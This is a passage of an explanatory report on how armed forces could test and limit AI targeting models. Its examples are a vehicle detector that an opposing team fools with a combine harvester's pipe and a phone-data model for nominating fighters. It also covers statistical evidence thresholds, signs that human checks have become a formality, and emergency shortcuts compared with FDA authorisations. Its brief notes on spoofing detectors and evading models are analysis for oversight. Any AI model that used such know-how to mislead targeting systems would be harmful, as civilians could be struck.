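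The opposing team then parks a combine harvester in a field with its unloading pipe sticking out. The detector mistakes the pipe for a gun barrel seven times out of ten. Retraining reduces the error rate to two in ten, which is still far too high at harvest time, so the army has to stop pursuing a drone that attacks on the detector's output alone. But analysts who watch the harvester for half a minute almost always recognise it, so the army can continue with a narrower use in which an analyst confirms every vehicle.

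During shadow running, a second team of analysts uses the detector on live video but can't request strikes. This team makes fewer mistakes than the team working without the detector, so the army lets one brigade use it.

The detector does not pass this sixth step. The army's limit is one wrongful strike in 100. To be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is lower, investigators would have to check about 300 strikes without finding a mistake. Most of the strikes are behind enemy lines, and investigators can establish what was hit in only 120 of them. Even if all 120 were correct, the true rate could be as high as 2.5 per cent. The brigade may keep using the detector with an analyst confirming each vehicle, but the army has too little evidence to justify giving it to other units.

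### People nominated from phone and social data

An intelligence service wants a model to score a million adults using their phone records and social-media contacts, then list the likely fighters. The service manages to write an indication that covers current members of an armed group's fighting wing and excludes police officers, clerics and relatives.

For the second step, testers need people whose true status they know from evidence that neither the model nor the analysts used. Captured personnel files might identify some fighters, but testers also need a great many confirmed civilians. If 10,000 of the million adults are fighters, a model with a sensitivity of 90 per cent and a specificity of 99 per cent flags 9,000 fighters and 9,900 civilians, so fewer than half of the people it flags are fighters. To raise that share to 95 per cent, it could flag only about 470 of the 990,000 civilians,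 or one in 2,100. To be reasonably sure that it was that good, testers would have to run it on roughly 6,300 confirmed civilians without a false alarm.

Nobody can easily confirm that 6,300 people are not secretly fighters. Testers could choose elderly women and hospital staff, who are easier to confirm as civilians, but the civilians most at risk are young men whose friends and cousins include fighters. If testers rely on analysts' opinions of these men, they learn only how often the model agrees with the analysts. The model therefore stops at the second step.

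The model would have trouble with the later steps too. Phone habits differ between cities and change when families flee. A fighter can defeat the model by swapping phones with a neighbour, which also endangers the neighbour. Shadow running would produce a list of names that nobody could check.

### Options when the evidence runs out

A force can limit a model to the uses that its test results support. The army could use its detector only on land that civilians have left, but it would then lose the detector's help where mistakes do the most harm. It would also have to confirm that the civilians had left.

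It can also require independent confirmation of each target. If the detector marks 500 vehicles a day and an analyst needs ten minutes to check each against other evidence, the checks take 83 hours, which would occupy 11 analysts on eight-hour shifts. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the law to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence. It argues that people can grasp very little of a situation in under three seconds and gain little more after about seven. It relies partly on a laboratory study of drivers, whose task was probably simpler than judging whether a man is a fighter. The group regards five seconds as a bare minimum, and it would not be enough time to recognise the harvester.

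An interpretable model might help with the phone data. An officer could see that a man scored highly because he kept calling a suspicious number, and find out that the number belonged to a pharmacy. But such a model may be less accurate, and an enemy who learns its rules can evade it. It also doesn't provide the missing ground truth, so it could at most suggest whom analysts should investigate. Even that would expose many civilians to surveillance, and officers short of time might start to treat the list of suspects as a list of targets.

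The last option is to do without the model. The comparison in the second step gives an estimate of the harm this would cause. For the armoured vehicles, the estimate is 15 more wrongful identifications in every 2,000 scenes. There is no estimate for the phone model, so its defenders have no basis for saying that more people will die if it isn't used.

### Signs that the procedure has become a formality

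Officials can complete every step on paper without being willing to stop. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by Congress's watchdog, which found that the Pentagon's AI projects don't always closely follow its own guidelines. The projects surveyed included systems for recognising targets.

The clearest warning sign is that no model has ever failed a step. Another is that officials narrow the indication after a bad result to exclude the conditions in which the model failed, but units keep using it in those conditions. It is also a warning sign if officials raise the suspension rate once the model reaches it, or if the opposing team reports to the supplier.

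If operators accept 99 per cent of a model's suggestions, the model may be excellent, or the operators may have stopped checking them. Supervisors can test whether operators are checking by adding known mistakes to the suggestions during exercises. If operators approve 40 of 50 planted mistakes, their approval is weak evidence that a suggestion is correct.

The US directive may even encourage this kind of formality, because a developer can avoid both senior reviews by keeping an operator in charge of selecting targets. The exemption sets no minimum time for the operator to decide and doesn't specify what evidence they must see.

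### States that cannot wait

A country under invasion may object that it could lose the war before it finished these steps. *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* recommends "caution, pause, and review" until states have more experience with military AI. CSIS argues that indefinite caution is not neutral, because Russia already uses fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learns from every engagement. It wants the US military to start experimenting in its own exercises now, which would let testers begin the early steps before a war.

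Once the US government has declared an emergency, the FDA may authorise an unapproved drug or vaccine if it is reasonable to believe that the treatment may be effective, if its known and potential benefits outweigh the risks, and if there is no adequate approved alternative. The FDA can revoke the authorisation when new evidence comes in.

The FDA's record during the COVID-19 pandemic shows both the value and the danger of this. In March 2020 it authorised the malaria drugs chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients on very little evidence, then withdrew the authorisation in June. RECOVERY, a large British randomised trial, found that 27 per cent of patients given hydroxychloroquine died within 28 days, compared with 25 per cent of those given usual care. For vaccines, the agency asked for large randomised trials and about two months of follow-up before it authorised any.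 Trials could also be fast. RECOVERY enrolled its first patient in March 2020, and by mid-June it had shown that dexamethasone, a steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators from 41 to 29 per cent.

An invaded state could similarly shorten the procedure without abandoning it. Writing an indication takes only an afternoon. Testers could run the third, fourth and fifth steps at the same time, for days instead of months, and commanders could start with front-line areas that civilians have left. The state would accept more uncertainty about the error rate, so it would need the follow-up and the suspension rule more. On these terms it could probably use the detector for armoured vehicles early. The phone model would still not qualify, because an emergency isn't evidence that its nominations are right.

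The US directive also has an emergency clause. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews, but the separate requirement to test the weapon still applies. Unlike the FDA's emergency powers, the clause doesn't specify when a waiver ends or require anyone to collect evidence while it lasts. It also doesn't define urgent need. A government defending its own cities has a strong case for a waiver, but the case is much weaker for an operation that planners have had months or years to prepare, as Caine said they had for the attack on Iran.
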